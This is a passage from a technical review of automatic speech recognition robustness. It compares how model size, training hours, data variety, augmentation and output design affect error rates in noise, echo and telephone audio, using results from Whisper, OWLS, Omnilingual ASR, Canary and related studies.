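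The benefit seems to stop at Medium, because large-v3 loses about as much accuracy as Medium at 0 dB and slightly more at 10 and 20 dB. This may come from how Li and colleagues chose their recordings. They used a system based on large-v3 to flag doubtful clean recordings for inspection, which probably lowered that model's clean WER and made its losses in noise look larger. Large-v3 still makes the fewest errors of the five models at every noise level.

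Li and colleagues then passed the transcripts to a search engine and scored the results with nDCG@10. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. They compared BM25, which matches keywords, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that matches texts by meaning.

| Input to the search engine | Keywords, clean | Keywords, 0 dB | Meaning, clean | Meaning, 0 dB |
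|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 0.297 | 0.234 | 0.586 | 0.467 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.359 | 0.337 | 0.645 | 0.612 |
| The original written query | 0.391 | – | 0.669 | – |

Neural search on Tiny's transcripts scores higher than keyword search on large-v3's, even when Tiny's audio is noisy and large-v3's is clean. Keyword search scores only 0.391 even with a perfect transcript, so most of the difference comes from the neural engine being better at search. Li and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that matching by meaning makes up for transcription errors.

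A fairer measure is the share of its perfect-transcript score that each engine keeps. With Tiny's transcripts at 0 dB, the neural engine keeps 70% and keyword search keeps 60%, so matching by meaning compensates for some errors. But it offers little extra protection as the noise rises. From clean audio to 0 dB, both engines lose about a fifth of their score with Tiny and about a twentieth with large-v3. Someone building voice search for noisy audio should probably improve the search engine before buying a larger recogniser, but the larger recogniser helps with either engine.

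SQuTR also tests models from other families, including Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which is close to large-v3 in size. Its error rate is higher than large-v3's on clean English (4.5% against 3.3%) but lower at 0 dB (7.0% against 7.8%). In Chinese, its character error rate rises from 3.1% on clean audio to 5.4% at 0 dB, while large-v3's rises from 8.8% to 17.3%. Whisper's total training hours are a poor guide to its Chinese results because so few of those hours are in Chinese.

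But models can be more robust in a language with fewer hours of training data. In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026) tested several Whisper models and two older designs, QuartzNet and Conformer, on volunteers' recordings in English, Italian and German. They added white noise and background recordings, and changed the pitch and speed. Larger models were generally more robust, though changes to timing and frequency still worsened their performance. The models were more stable in Italian and German than in English, the language with by far the most Whisper data. Katkov and colleagues suspect this is because Italian and German spelling follows pronunciation more closely.

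### Do rankings hold across conditions and languages?

In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called WildASR from real speech in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They tested seven systems, five of them commercial, on audio with one alteration at a time. For room echo, they used reverberation times from 0.4 to 1.6 seconds. For clipping, they flattened the loudest 40% of the signal, as happens when someone shouts into a cheap microphone. They also inserted three or five short bursts of noise between stretches of speech.

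The table gives error rates on FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud. The English figures are WERs and the others are CERs.

| System | English, clean | English, echo | English, clipping | English, noise bursts | Chinese, echo | Japanese, echo | Korean, echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8% | 4.1% | 5.7% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% | 4.7% | 7.9% | 4.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
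| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.8% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 4.5% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 6.3% |
| Scribe V1 | 3.6% | 5.1% | 5.6% | 11.3% | 16.5% | 14.7% | 9.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 4.2% | 6.8% | 8.5% | 5.5% | 13.1% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.8% | 9.5% | 12.6% | 9.8% | 11.1% | 46.2% | 44.1% |
| Nova 2 | 6.0% | 31.0% | 60.4% | 8.2% | 23.3% | 17.1% | 30.8% |

On echoing speech, the two Gemini models come first and second in all four languages. Tay and colleagues write that rankings "fluctuate wildly across languages", which is fair here only for the models below them. For example, Qwen2-Audio makes fewer errors than Whisper on echoing Chinese but about five times as many on echoing Japanese.

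Rankings also change with the type of damage and the language, so a single robustness score for each system would hide large differences. Scribe V1, from ElevenLabs, has the lowest error rate on clipped English speech and the highest on English speech with noise bursts. Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest error rate with noise bursts in English, but in Chinese its error rate almost doubles, from 6.1% to 11.9%, and it falls behind three other systems, including Whisper.

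Conversation is much harder to transcribe than text read aloud. For recordings of spontaneous English, the seven systems' average error rate is 19.9% on the original audio and 31.9% with echo. It rises to 87.6% with noise bursts, although each burst lasts less than half a second. In Japanese and Korean the averages exceed 100%, so some systems must be adding a lot of text that nobody said. Human listeners averaged a 4.7% error rate on WildASR's recordings.

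We can learn little about scale from these results because the makers of the five commercial systems don't publish their parameter counts. Outsiders can't tell whether Gemini's lead comes from a larger network, more training speech or something else.

### Telephone and compressed audio

Tay and colleagues also passed the recordings through two telephone codecs, G.711 and GSM, which compress speech for transmission and remove everything above 4,000 Hz. G.711 is common on landlines and internet calls, and GSM comes from older mobile phones.

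On average, G.711 raises the WER on FLEURS English by 6.3 points, but nearly all of that comes from Qwen2-Audio, whose WER jumps from 5.8% to 48.3%. The average for the other six systems rises from 3.8% to 4.2%. Missing high frequencies can't explain Qwen2-Audio's failure, because GSM removes them too and Qwen2-Audio's WER with GSM is only 8.8%. The cause may be repetition loops, since one of the failed transcripts that Tay and colleagues print for telephone audio repeats a label for sighing over and over.

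An ordinary phone line does little harm to most current systems when the speaker is reading English aloud. The effect is less predictable in conversation, where GSM adds an average of 3 points to the error rate for spontaneous English and 28 for spontaneous Korean.

Very small models may lose more accuracy on telephone audio than larger ones. *ufakzeka-kulak* (2026) describes a Turkish recogniser with 31.6 million parameters, slightly fewer than Whisper Tiny. Telephone audio raises its WER on the Turkish part of FLEURS by 3.7 points, while G.711 raises Whisper large-v3's WER on the English part by only 0.6 points. The languages and training data also differ, so this is weak evidence for an effect of size.

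In the same Turkish test, the effect of compression depends heavily on the bit rate. Opus, a codec used for internet calls, adds 0.4 points on FLEURS at 12,000 bits per second and 5.2 at 6,000. On volunteers' recordings, it adds 1.1 and 7.5 points at the same rates. It is therefore hard to tell how difficult a compressed recording will be without knowing its bit rate.

Tests of newer codecs are often designed to compare codecs, not recognisers. *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?* (2026) compares seven neural codecs, using Whisper large-v3 as a fixed recogniser and a 600-million-parameter Parakeet as a check. This design is right for choosing a codec, but testing whether more training data protects against compression would require running models of similar size, trained on different amounts of data, on the same compressed calls.

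## What happens when only the data or only the size changes?

Comparing finished speech recognisers can't show why one is more robust, because they differ in too many ways. A controlled experiment removes most of those differences. Researchers train several versions of a network, vary only the amount of data or only the number of parameters, and give every version the same tests. If the error rate falls, that change is very probably the cause.

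Researchers still have to decide how long to train each copy. A network that goes through 5 hours of speech three times makes far fewer adjustments than one that goes through 90 hours three times, so it might do worse only because it trained less. *Neyshekar* (2026), which presents a collection of Persian speech, controls for this by giving every copy of Whisper Small 1,425 parameter updates. The copy trained on 5 hours went through its data about 28 times and had a WER of 26.3%, while the copy trained on 91.5 hours went through its data 1.6 times and had a WER of 14.5%. New recordings evidently helped more than extra repeats of old ones, although there was only one training run for each amount.

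Most controlled experiments also report only plain WER on ordinary recordings, which makes it hard to tell general accuracy from robustness. Suppose a recogniser gets 10% of words wrong on clean audio and 30% in noise. If more data halves both error rates, to 5% and 15%, its WER degradation (WERD) falls from 20 points to 10, but noise still triples its errors. If more data instead leaves the clean error rate at 10% and cuts the noisy rate to 20%, WERD is again 10 points, but noise now only doubles the errors. The first change improves speech recognition generally, while the second improves how the recogniser handles noise. To distinguish them, experiments need to test every copy of the recogniser on both clean and noisy audio.

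### Whisper on less data

In 2022 Radford and colleagues trained versions of Whisper Medium on 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% of their data and compared them with a version trained on all of it. They chose each final model by its performance on held-out recordings, so the versions didn't all train for equally long. The English figures below are averages over 12 test sets, and the multilingual figures come from FLEURS. Most steps double the data, but the last goes from 8% to 100%, so the table also gives each fall in WER per tenfold increase in hours.

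| Training hours | English WER | Fall per tenfold (points) | Multilingual WER | Fall per tenfold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | – | 92.4% | – |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 36.2 | 72.7% | 65.4 |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 17.3 | 56.6% | 53.5 |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 7.0 | 45.0% | 38.5 |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 4.7 | 36.4% | 28.6 |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 0.9 | 29.2% | 6.6 |

The English gains flatten sharply. Increasing the training data from 3,405 to 54,486 hours lowers WER by 19.6 points, but a further 12.5-fold increase lowers it by only one more. The gains shrank even relative to the errors that remained, since each tenfold increase in data cut English errors by about 57% up to 54,486 hours and by about 8% beyond that. The hours include other languages and translation, so if the subsets had the same mix as the full dataset, the flattening began at roughly 35,000 hours of English.

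Radford and colleagues suggest that English accuracy may have been approaching the human limit. On 25 varied recordings, the best of five professional transcription services had a WER only 1.15 points lower than Whisper's. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the gains also slowed in the multilingual test, where the model still got 29.2% of words wrong. They also suggest that the models may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to benefit from so much data, or that adding more data may no longer help much. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Ngo and colleagues saw similarly small gains when they increased the training data for a much smaller network from 50,000 to 1 million hours.

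The flattening could help explain why Shah and colleagues found that training hours had only a minor influence on robustness. Their line for hours mostly reflects the difference between Whisper and the other models. Most of the other models were trained on at least 55,000 hours, and between about that amount and Whisper's total, Medium's English WER fell by only one point.

However, Shah and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose on altered audio, while Radford and colleagues tested the Medium copies only on ordinary recordings and used finished models for their experiment with added noise. Accuracy in heavy noise or echo could improve usefully even if the average barely changes, so the link between the two results is plausible but untested.

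The point where gains flatten also depends on the language and the model. *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025) reports that a recogniser trained further on Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, had a WER of 12.5% with 50 hours of data, 9.8% with 200, 7.7% with 1,000 and 7.1% with the full dataset of about 1,400. Most of the benefit came in the first 200 hours, but increasing the data from 100 to 1,000 hours still removed 30% of the errors.

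In *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the multilingual recogniser MMS improved by only 0.7 percentage points between 150 and 450 hours of training data. Phi-4, a language model that also accepts audio, kept improving up to 300 hours in five of six languages but got 5 points worse in Swahili. Neither test used altered audio, so both measured general accuracy.

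### Whisper at different sizes

Radford and colleagues trained five sizes of Whisper on the full dataset. The next table gives each model's average WER over 14 English test sets and its scores on the headset and distant recordings of the AMI meetings. The last column divides the distant score by the headset score.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Average WER | AMI headset | AMI distant | Rise (points) | Ratio |
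|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 | 24.1% | 27.6% | 58.1% | 30.5 | 2.11 |
| Base | 74 | 18.9% | 22.0% | 49.9% | 27.9 | 2.27 |
| Small | 244 | 14.0% | 19.0% | 39.6% | 20.6 | 2.08 |
| Medium | 769 | 12.3% | 16.6% | 36.0% | 19.4 | 2.17 |
| Large (original) | 1,550 | 12.2% | 16.4% | 36.9% | 20.5 | 2.25 |

In English, average WER falls by about 9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters from Tiny to Medium. Doubling the size from Medium to Large lowers it by only 0.1 points, so increasing size has diminishing returns, just as adding data does. Large still helps in languages where Whisper makes more mistakes. On volunteers' recordings in Lithuanian, for example, WER falls from 49.4% with Medium to 43.9% with Large.

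On AMI, whether larger models look more robust depends on the measure. Moving the microphone away raises Tiny's error rate by 30.5 points and Medium's by 19.4, so by WERD the larger model is clearly more robust. But the distant microphone roughly doubles the errors at every model size. The larger models transcribe meetings better in general, but these figures don't show that they cope especially well with distance.

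However, a larger network does seem to give some protection specifically against added noise. OpenAI trained Tiny and Medium on the same recordings, but in the spoken-search test by Li and colleagues, noise as loud as the voice multiplied Tiny's errors by 2.6 and Medium's by only 1.9. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) reports a similar result for several sizes of Whisper that were further trained on the same Javanese and Sundanese data. The smaller ones lost more accuracy as the noise increased.

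*Test-Time Compute Scaling for ASR with Depth-Conditioned Looped Transformers* (2026) allows the same check for training data. It describes a network that reuses its layers in a loop, trained on either 100 or 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks. LibriSpeech has a clean test set and another whose speakers are harder for software to transcribe.

| Training hours | Network width | WER, clean | WER, harder | Difference (points) | Ratio |
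|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 384 | 11.3% | 31.8% | 20.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 9.0% | 27.9% | 19.0 | 3.1 |
| 960 | 384 | 4.6% | 11.8% | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| 960 | 1,024 | 3.4% | 9.0% | 5.6 | 2.7 |

Width is the number of values in each of the network's internal vectors, and increasing it from 384 to 1,024 gives each layer roughly seven times as many parameters. At this small scale, extra data helps much more than extra size. The extra data cuts the difference in error between the two test sets by almost two thirds, but the ratio of the errors hardly changes, so most of the benefit is again lower error on both sets.

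### OWLS: up to 18 billion parameters

The largest public experiment of this kind is *OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a set of 13 models from Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA. The researchers followed Whisper's general approach but used only public data, which covers 150 languages. They trained seven model sizes, from 0.25 to 18 billion parameters, on 180,000 hours of audio, and trained the 1-billion-parameter model on six amounts of data, from 11,250 to 360,000 hours. Every model had the same settings and 675,000 updates.

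They describe the effect of size with a power law:

WER = β × N^α

Here N is the number of parameters, and β and α are chosen to fit the results. When α is negative, multiplying the size by a given factor always removes the same fraction of the errors. On FLEURS, the models' English WERs are 16.8%, 11.8%, 9.7%, 9.5%, 8.5%, 8.5% and 7.7%, from smallest to largest. A simple fit with N in billions gives β ≈ 11.2 and α ≈ −0.155, so each tenfold increase in size removes about 30% of the errors. The fit is only approximate, since it predicts 13.9% for the smallest model, which actually gets 16.8%. Most of the English improvement comes before 1 billion parameters.

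Chen and colleagues report that the size curves fit well, accounting for about 95% of the variation in scores (an R² of about 0.95). A language's training hours predicted its error rate much less well, with an R² of about 0.5. These two values don't measure the relative importance of size and data, because each size curve follows one language through seven models, while the data curve compares different languages, which also differ in spelling and in how closely their training recordings resemble the test. Radford and colleagues had found a closer relationship between hours and error rate for Whisper, with an R² of 0.83 and WER halving for every sixteenfold increase in a language's hours.

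Increasing the model's size from 1 billion to 9 billion parameters lowered the average word error rate (WER) from 59% to 45% in the 50 languages with the least training data. On six collections of English speech, increasing it from 0.25 billion to 9 billion parameters nearly halved the average WER, from 12.1% to 6.3%.

Extra data had a more uneven effect. Some languages barely improved as the total rose from 22,500 to 180,000 hours, and a few got worse, perhaps because similar languages interfered with each other. Chen and colleagues had made the smaller datasets by sampling evenly from the full one, so each increase added more of the same kinds of recording. They then added 180,000 hours from YouTube, and several of the languages that had stopped improving got a lot better. They conclude that adding data soon stops helping unless the data also becomes more diverse.

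The Dutch results are good evidence for this. An eightfold increase in the same kinds of speech had brought little improvement, but adding YouTube audio brought a large improvement while raising the Dutch total only from 1,700 to about 2,900 hours. The Korean results are less convincing because the amount of audio rose almost twelvefold as its variety increased.

The 18-billion-parameter model gained little from the extra audio. Its error rate stayed at 2.0% on clean LibriSpeech and 4.8% on Mandarin. It fell from 7.5% to 7.2% on Japanese television and from 15.2% to 15.0% on Korean conversation. These tests use collections already in the model's training data, so new kinds of recording could help only a little.

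Chen and colleagues did not test altered audio. They describe the six English collections as a test of robustness to different domains, but their training data includes all six, as well as FLEURS. OWLS therefore measures general accuracy on familiar kinds of speech. One of its experiments suggests that size can lower error rates without much improving how well a model recognizes sounds. Chen and colleagues converted Japanese and Taiwanese Mandarin transcripts to a single spelling system, so that choosing the wrong characters for the right sounds didn't count as an error. By that measure, the large models were only slightly better than the small ones, which were already strong. Most of the benefit of size was in choosing the right characters, which wouldn't necessarily help a model transcribe speech recorded in an echoing room.

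### Pre-training hours against size

We can compare the effects of data and size within one design using Meta's Omnilingual ASR, a family of models for more than 1,600 languages. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) pre-trained encoders on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech. They then trained these encoders and some older ones to transcribe, all on the same transcribed data. The table gives character error rates (CER).

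| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Pre-training hours | Audiobooks | FLEURS | Common Voice | Omnilingual corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMS | 317 | 491,000 | 4.1% | 14.2% | 22.2% | 29.1% |
| OmniASR 0.3B | 317 | 4,300,000 | 4.1% | 12.0% | 20.2% | 26.4% |
| OmniASR 3B | 3,046 | 4,300,000 | 2.7% | 8.0% | 16.2% | 22.8% |

Across four tests, using nearly nine times as much pre-training audio removes between 0% and 15% of the errors, while using nearly ten times as many parameters removes between 14% and 34%. Adding parameters helps more on every test, even though the larger audio collection also covers more languages. The difference is smallest on the Omnilingual corpus, which contains spontaneous speech recorded in everyday, often noisy places. These are still general error rates, with no clean version of each recording for comparison.

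Keren and colleagues also measured the effect of training on varied sources. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on all but one of several collections, then tested it on the one left out. They compared it with the same network trained for the same number of updates on MMS-lab alone, a collection of mostly religious recordings that covers the same languages. On FLEURS, the model trained on mixed sources had a CER of 21.0%, compared with 35.7% for the MMS-lab model. Training on mixed sources also gave a lower CER on Common Voice (33.5% against 43.4%) and audiobooks (4.3% against 6.3%). The mixed sources contain more hours as well as more variety, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but it shows a large combined benefit on unfamiliar recordings.

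### More data and noisy audio

Very few experiments vary the amount of training data and then test noisy speech. An early one is *Improving noise robustness of automatic speech recognition via parallel data* (2019). A new recogniser processed noisy copies of clean speech and learned to match an existing recogniser's output for the clean versions, so no one had to write transcripts. The new recogniser's error rate fell as the training data grew from 800 to about 4,800 hours, then rose slightly as the data grew to 8,000 hours. The paper suggests that there were only about 4,800 hours of distinct noise, and that the network began to overfit once the noises repeated. If so, the variety of noise limited the improvement, rather than the amount of speech.

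In *TeleASR-Amharic*, Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026) directly compared adding training data with artificially damaging the training audio. Their test uses studio recordings of eight people reading 30.6 hours of scripted customer-service dialogue in Amharic, an Ethiopian language. Software then imitates weak microphones, background noise and several kinds of phone connection. The harshest, a poor 2G mobile call, keeps only the frequencies from 400 to 2,500 Hz, adds heavy noise, hum and distortion, and silences one to three stretches of up to a fifth of a second each.

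The best public model on average was Ethio-ASR-Amharic, whose WER rose from 40.6% on the clean studio recordings to 79.4% on the simulated 2G call. Marilign and colleagues trained it further with a larger corpus of 1,115 hours, with simulated phone damage on some of the training recordings, or with both. Extra data alone consistently beat simulated damage alone. Combining them, with damage on 10% of the recordings, worked best on the degraded audio and cut WER on the simulated 2G call to 60.7%. It is surprising that extra data beat simulated damage, because the damage came from the same software that produced the test conditions, which should have given it an advantage.

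This is the clearest case here of data reducing degradation and not just general error. Retraining slightly raised the WER on ordinary read speech, from 23.2% to 25.8% for the best retrained version. But the difference between read speech and the 2G call shrank from 56.2 points to at most 34.9, and the ratio from 3.4 to at most 2.4. The read speech has different speakers and vocabulary from the phone dialogues, however, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to sound quality. The extra data also included 426 hours from four regional dialects, so variety increased along with quantity. The total of 1,115 hours is far below the level at which Whisper's English gains flattened.

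Marilign and colleagues also tested several sizes of Meta's OmniASR. Among its CTC models, average WER over eight conditions fell from 67.9% with 300 million parameters to 61.1% with 1 billion and 58.3% with 7 billion. But larger models were not always more robust. A 7-billion-parameter version with a language-model decoder had the lowest WER on clean studio speech, 31.6%, yet its WER rose to 84.3% on a simulated modern phone line. Between the same two conditions, the WER of the much smaller Ethio-ASR-Amharic rose from 40.6% to 49.3%.

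Keren and colleagues, who developed Omnilingual ASR, tested whether noise affects it more in languages with little training data. They used software to estimate the background noise in each test recording, then compared languages with under 10 hours of transcribed training speech, 10 to 50 hours, and more than 50. In all three groups, errors were highest in the noisiest 1% of recordings, dropped quickly after that, and stayed fairly level through the rest. Even in the next-noisiest 4%, the 7-billion-parameter model with a language-model decoder had an average CER of 10% or less in every group. They conclude that sensitivity to noise did not depend on how many hours of training speech a language had.

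That result is about the hours of training data per language within one model, not the model's total hours. All the languages share one network, which had learned from 4.3 million hours of untranscribed audio, so noise in recordings of every other language can help it recognize a language with eight hours of transcripts. The noisy and quiet recordings also contain different sentences and speakers, and the noise levels are only estimates. A direct test would train the same network on, say, 50,000 and 500,000 hours of similar audio, then run both copies on the same recordings with and without noise.

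## What besides size and training hours makes a recogniser robust?

NVIDIA's Canary and its larger Parakeet RNN-T each have about 1 billion parameters. Canary was trained on 85,000 hours of speech and Parakeet on 64,000. When Speech Robust Bench applies special effects to LibriSpeech, such as changes of speed and pitch, Canary's word error rate (WER) rises by 12.7 points and Parakeet's by only 3.7. Neither size nor training hours can plausibly explain this threefold gap, because the models differ little in size and Canary was trained on more speech.

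Researchers have proposed that robustness also depends on what the training recordings contain, whether developers deliberately damage them, whether they come with transcripts, and how the model turns sound into text.

### What the recordings contain

Canary makes fewer errors than Whisper Large V2 on clean audiobooks in all four of its languages, which fits its first place on the Open ASR Leaderboard. The comparison changes when the audio is altered. The table gives WER degradation (WERD) in points, from the appendix of the benchmark by Shah and colleagues.

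| Audiobooks | Special effects: Canary | Special effects: Whisper | Environmental noise: Canary | Environmental noise: Whisper | White noise: Canary | White noise: Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| German | 12.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Spanish | 16.0 | 4.0 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| French | 13.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 8.3 |

In white noise, Canary does slightly better than Whisper in three of the four languages, but it loses two to eight times as much accuracy as Whisper to special effects. Its big losses come from a few perturbations: echo, real rooms, and changes of speed and pitch. Canary is therefore probably not worse at handling damaged sound in general. Size doesn't explain the losses either, since Whisper Medium has fewer parameters than Canary and loses only 2.1 points to special effects in English.

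Shah and colleagues' explanation is again the variety of Whisper's web training audio, which OpenAI keeps private. The main evidence that this audio included such effects is that Whisper copes well with them, which is what the explanation is meant to account for.

On spatial acoustics, NVIDIA's four Parakeet models lose between 8.0 and 10.4 points on LibriSpeech, and its Canary model loses 9.3. This shared weakness would be expected if NVIDIA's training data contained few echoing recordings. On special effects, however, the Parakeets lose 3.7 to 7.3 points and Canary loses 12.7, so much of that weakness is specific to Canary. Parakeet's private recordings might have included more edited audio, but Canary also handles four languages and has a different output design, and either of those could explain the difference.

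The model card for a later Canary model, *canary-1b-flash*, gives some idea of the speech NVIDIA trains on. It lists audiobooks, telephone conversations, newspaper text read aloud, parliamentary speeches and volunteers' recordings. Most of these involve someone speaking fairly close to a microphone, but the list also includes the People's Speech, a large and very mixed collection.

### Damaging the training audio on purpose

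Developers who lack recordings of speech in noisy kitchens can simulate them by altering clean recordings. To add noise, software picks a random stretch of a noise recording, scales it to a chosen signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and adds it to the speech. At an SNR of 5 dB, the noise has 56% of the amplitude of the speech. To imitate a room, the software convolves the speech with a room impulse response. It can also change the speed by squeezing or stretching the recording in time. A ten-second sentence played 10% faster lasts 9.1 seconds, and its pitch rises by 10%. None of these changes alters the words, so the original transcript still applies and making new examples takes only computing time.

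Oglic, Cvetkovic and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Waveform-Based Acoustic Models*, describe mathematically what this does. Ordinary training minimises a penalty at the recordings themselves:

ordinary penalty = −(1/n) × Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of n short stretches of audio, yᵢ is its correct label, and p is the probability that the network gives to that label. With augmentation, each stretch has m altered versions, and the penalty becomes an average over all of them:

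augmented penalty = −(1/nm) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(yᵢ | xᵢⱼ)

Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 90% on a clean recording, 50% when a filter muffles it and 20% in noise. The penalty on the clean version is only 0.11, so training on clean recordings alone would change the network little. The average penalty over all three versions is 0.80, so training on all of them will keep adjusting the network until it does better on the damaged ones too. To keep the average low, the network has to be right on a range of sounds similar to each recording.

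It is hard to choose which alterations to train on, because nobody can list every noise, at every level, that a recogniser will encounter. Oglic and colleagues say that models trained with a set of everyday noises do much better in similar conditions but still make far more errors in new ones.

Their solution was to train on clean speech altered with a combination of white noise and filters that pass or block particular frequency bands, rather than with imitations of real noises. They hoped this would stop the network from depending on any one part of the signal. Tested on AURORA4, a standard collection of noisy speech, they report a relative improvement of more than 150% in unfamiliar conditions. An error rate can't fall by more than 100%, so this presumably means that the old error rate was over 2.5 times the new one. Although the method used no recorded noise, its results were competitive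 with those of models trained on the same types of noise as the test.

### When does noisy training help?

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models* (Baranger and Maison, 2025) examines both the benefits and drawbacks of augmentation. Its task is simpler than transcription because the software only has to identify which of 35 commands, such as a digit or "yes", a one-second recording contains.

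They built 40 small networks, with 20,000 to 37 million parameters, and trained them on 25 hours of commands. They left one version of the training data clean and mixed either vehicle and motor sounds, or explosions and gunshots, or both into the others, at random signal-to-noise ratios from −5 to 25 dB. All the noisy tests used 5 dB. The table shows the error rate of the best model in each setting. The last column shows the results when the input was the internal vectors of a HuBERT model already trained to transcribe speech, instead of a spectrogram.

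| Test | Clean training | Noisy training | Noisy training, HuBERT vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean commands | 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Commands in the training noises | 13.2% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| New recordings of similar noises | 15.0% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Other kinds of noise | 12.5% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Digits from another speech collection | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Commands from Common Voice volunteers | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |

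Training on noisy audio more than halved the best error rate in every noisy test, including the one with unfamiliar kinds of noise. But it nearly doubled the error rate on Common Voice, which had new voices and microphones but no added noise, so training on noise evidently doesn't make a network more robust to new voices.

Training with noise also appears to help more when judged by the best models than by the average. Baranger and Maison add each network's change in accuracy on clean commands to its change on another test, then average these totals over all 40 networks. When the networks trained with vehicle noise, the average total rose by 18 points on a test with the same noises, but by only 5 points on a test with other kinds of noise. When they trained with only explosions and gunshots, the average total for other kinds of noise fell slightly. Steady sounds like engines may be more useful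 in training because they cover the whole command, while a gunshot leaves most of it unchanged.

One of their measures, which divides each network's original gap between two accuracies by its new gap, can be misleading. By this measure, vehicle noise made the networks about 31 times more robust on Common Voice, even though accuracy there fell. The average ratio becomes enormous if even one network has almost no gap left, and a network can close the gap by getting worse on the familiar test. WERD has the same weakness in a milder form.

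Larger networks were usually more accurate in this experiment, but some smaller or simpler ones beat them, even in noise. The networks were all tiny and trained on very little speech, so the result may not apply to a model like Whisper.

The experiment also bears on an older disagreement about whether recognisers should take spectrograms or raw audio as input. Oglic and colleagues cite comparisons of human and machine listening which suggest that the usual spectrogram-like summaries discard information that would help in noise, which would favour raw audio. But Baranger and Maison found that spectrograms far outperformed raw audio when they trained on clean commands. With only 25 hours of speech, a network probably can't learn a better summary than the one engineers already use. The result might differ with thousands of hours.

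Augmentation has mostly replaced earlier approaches, such as removing the noise first or designing features based on human hearing. Shah and colleagues say handcrafted features have fallen out of favour because networks now learn their own. When the source of the problem is known, such as a few noisy machines in a factory, adding recordings of it to the training audio is still worth trying. Anyone who does this should test the result on new speakers as well as new noise.

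### Why might 60,000 hours of audiobooks teach so little?

Shah and colleagues say that wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT "severely lack robustness" despite pre-training on 60,000 hours of speech. The models do especially badly on accents, social gatherings and rooms.

The narrow range of audiobook speech is part of the reason, but the training task probably matters too. In self-supervised pre-training, the network is trained to predict what belongs in a hidden stretch of sound, so it learns anything that helps, including the reader's voice and the hum of the room. It gets no signal that "seven" in a kitchen and "seven" in a studio are the same word. With transcripts, both recordings have the same label, so the network gets a lower penalty by relying on what they share and ignoring the sound of the kitchen. Varied audio with transcripts should therefore teach a network which differences don't matter,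 while untranscribed audio mainly teaches it what speech sounds like.

The next table gives plain WERs, calculated by adding each model's clean LibriSpeech WER back to its degradation. This avoids penalising models for being unusually good at LibriSpeech.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Human-transcribed or web-transcribed hours | Accented English | Meetings, distant microphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
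| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 317 | 960 | 23.0% | 62.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, self-trained | 317 | 960 | 15.3% | 52.4% |
| Robust wav2vec 2.0 | 317 | 960 | 16.5% | 53.7% |
| HuBERT Large | 317 | 960 | 16.2% | 53.1% |
| Whisper Base | 74 | 680,000 | 15.9% | 45.4% |
| Whisper Small | 244 | 680,000 | 10.8% | 35.7% |
| Parakeet CTC 0.6B | 600 | 64,000 | 7.8% | 36.5% |

Parakeet is the most useful comparison because its total training hours are close to HuBERT's and it uses the same output design as HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. It makes about half as many errors as HuBERT on accented speech and almost a third fewer in meetings. Parakeet is also nearly twice HuBERT's size, but the even larger HuBERT X-Large still gets 15.0% of words wrong on accented speech. The accent test's recordings come from Common Voice, so the test favours Parakeet a little if it was trained on Common Voice, as some of NVIDIA's other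 models were.

Robust wav2vec 2.0 was an early attempt to improve robustness by varying the untranscribed audio used in pre-training. In 2021 its developers at Facebook AI added telephone calls and volunteers' recordings to the audiobooks. It beats the version trained on only 960 hours, but it does no better than HuBERT Large or the self-trained wav2vec 2.0, both of which used only audiobooks as untranscribed audio.

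This result is disappointing for varied pre-training but not decisive, because the models also differ in other ways. HuBERT has a different pre-training task, and self-training gave the other wav2vec 2.0 model machine-written transcripts for its 60,000 hours. The human transcripts for all three models come from audiobooks. Training on those transcripts is the final stage, and it may be what limits robustness, since a network can be pre-trained on thousands of phone calls and then learn to transcribe only audiobooks.

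The command experiment suggests that pre-trained models contain useful information about voices. Switching from spectrograms to HuBERT's vectors cut the best error rate on Common Voice from 5.4% to 2.0%, even with noisy training. The untranscribed audiobooks may not explain the whole improvement, because this HuBERT model had also learned from transcripts.

### Does the output design matter?

When Shah and colleagues compared their models by output design, recurrent neural network transducers (RNN-T) lost less accuracy on ordinary perturbations than sequence-to-sequence or connectionist temporal classification (CTC) models.

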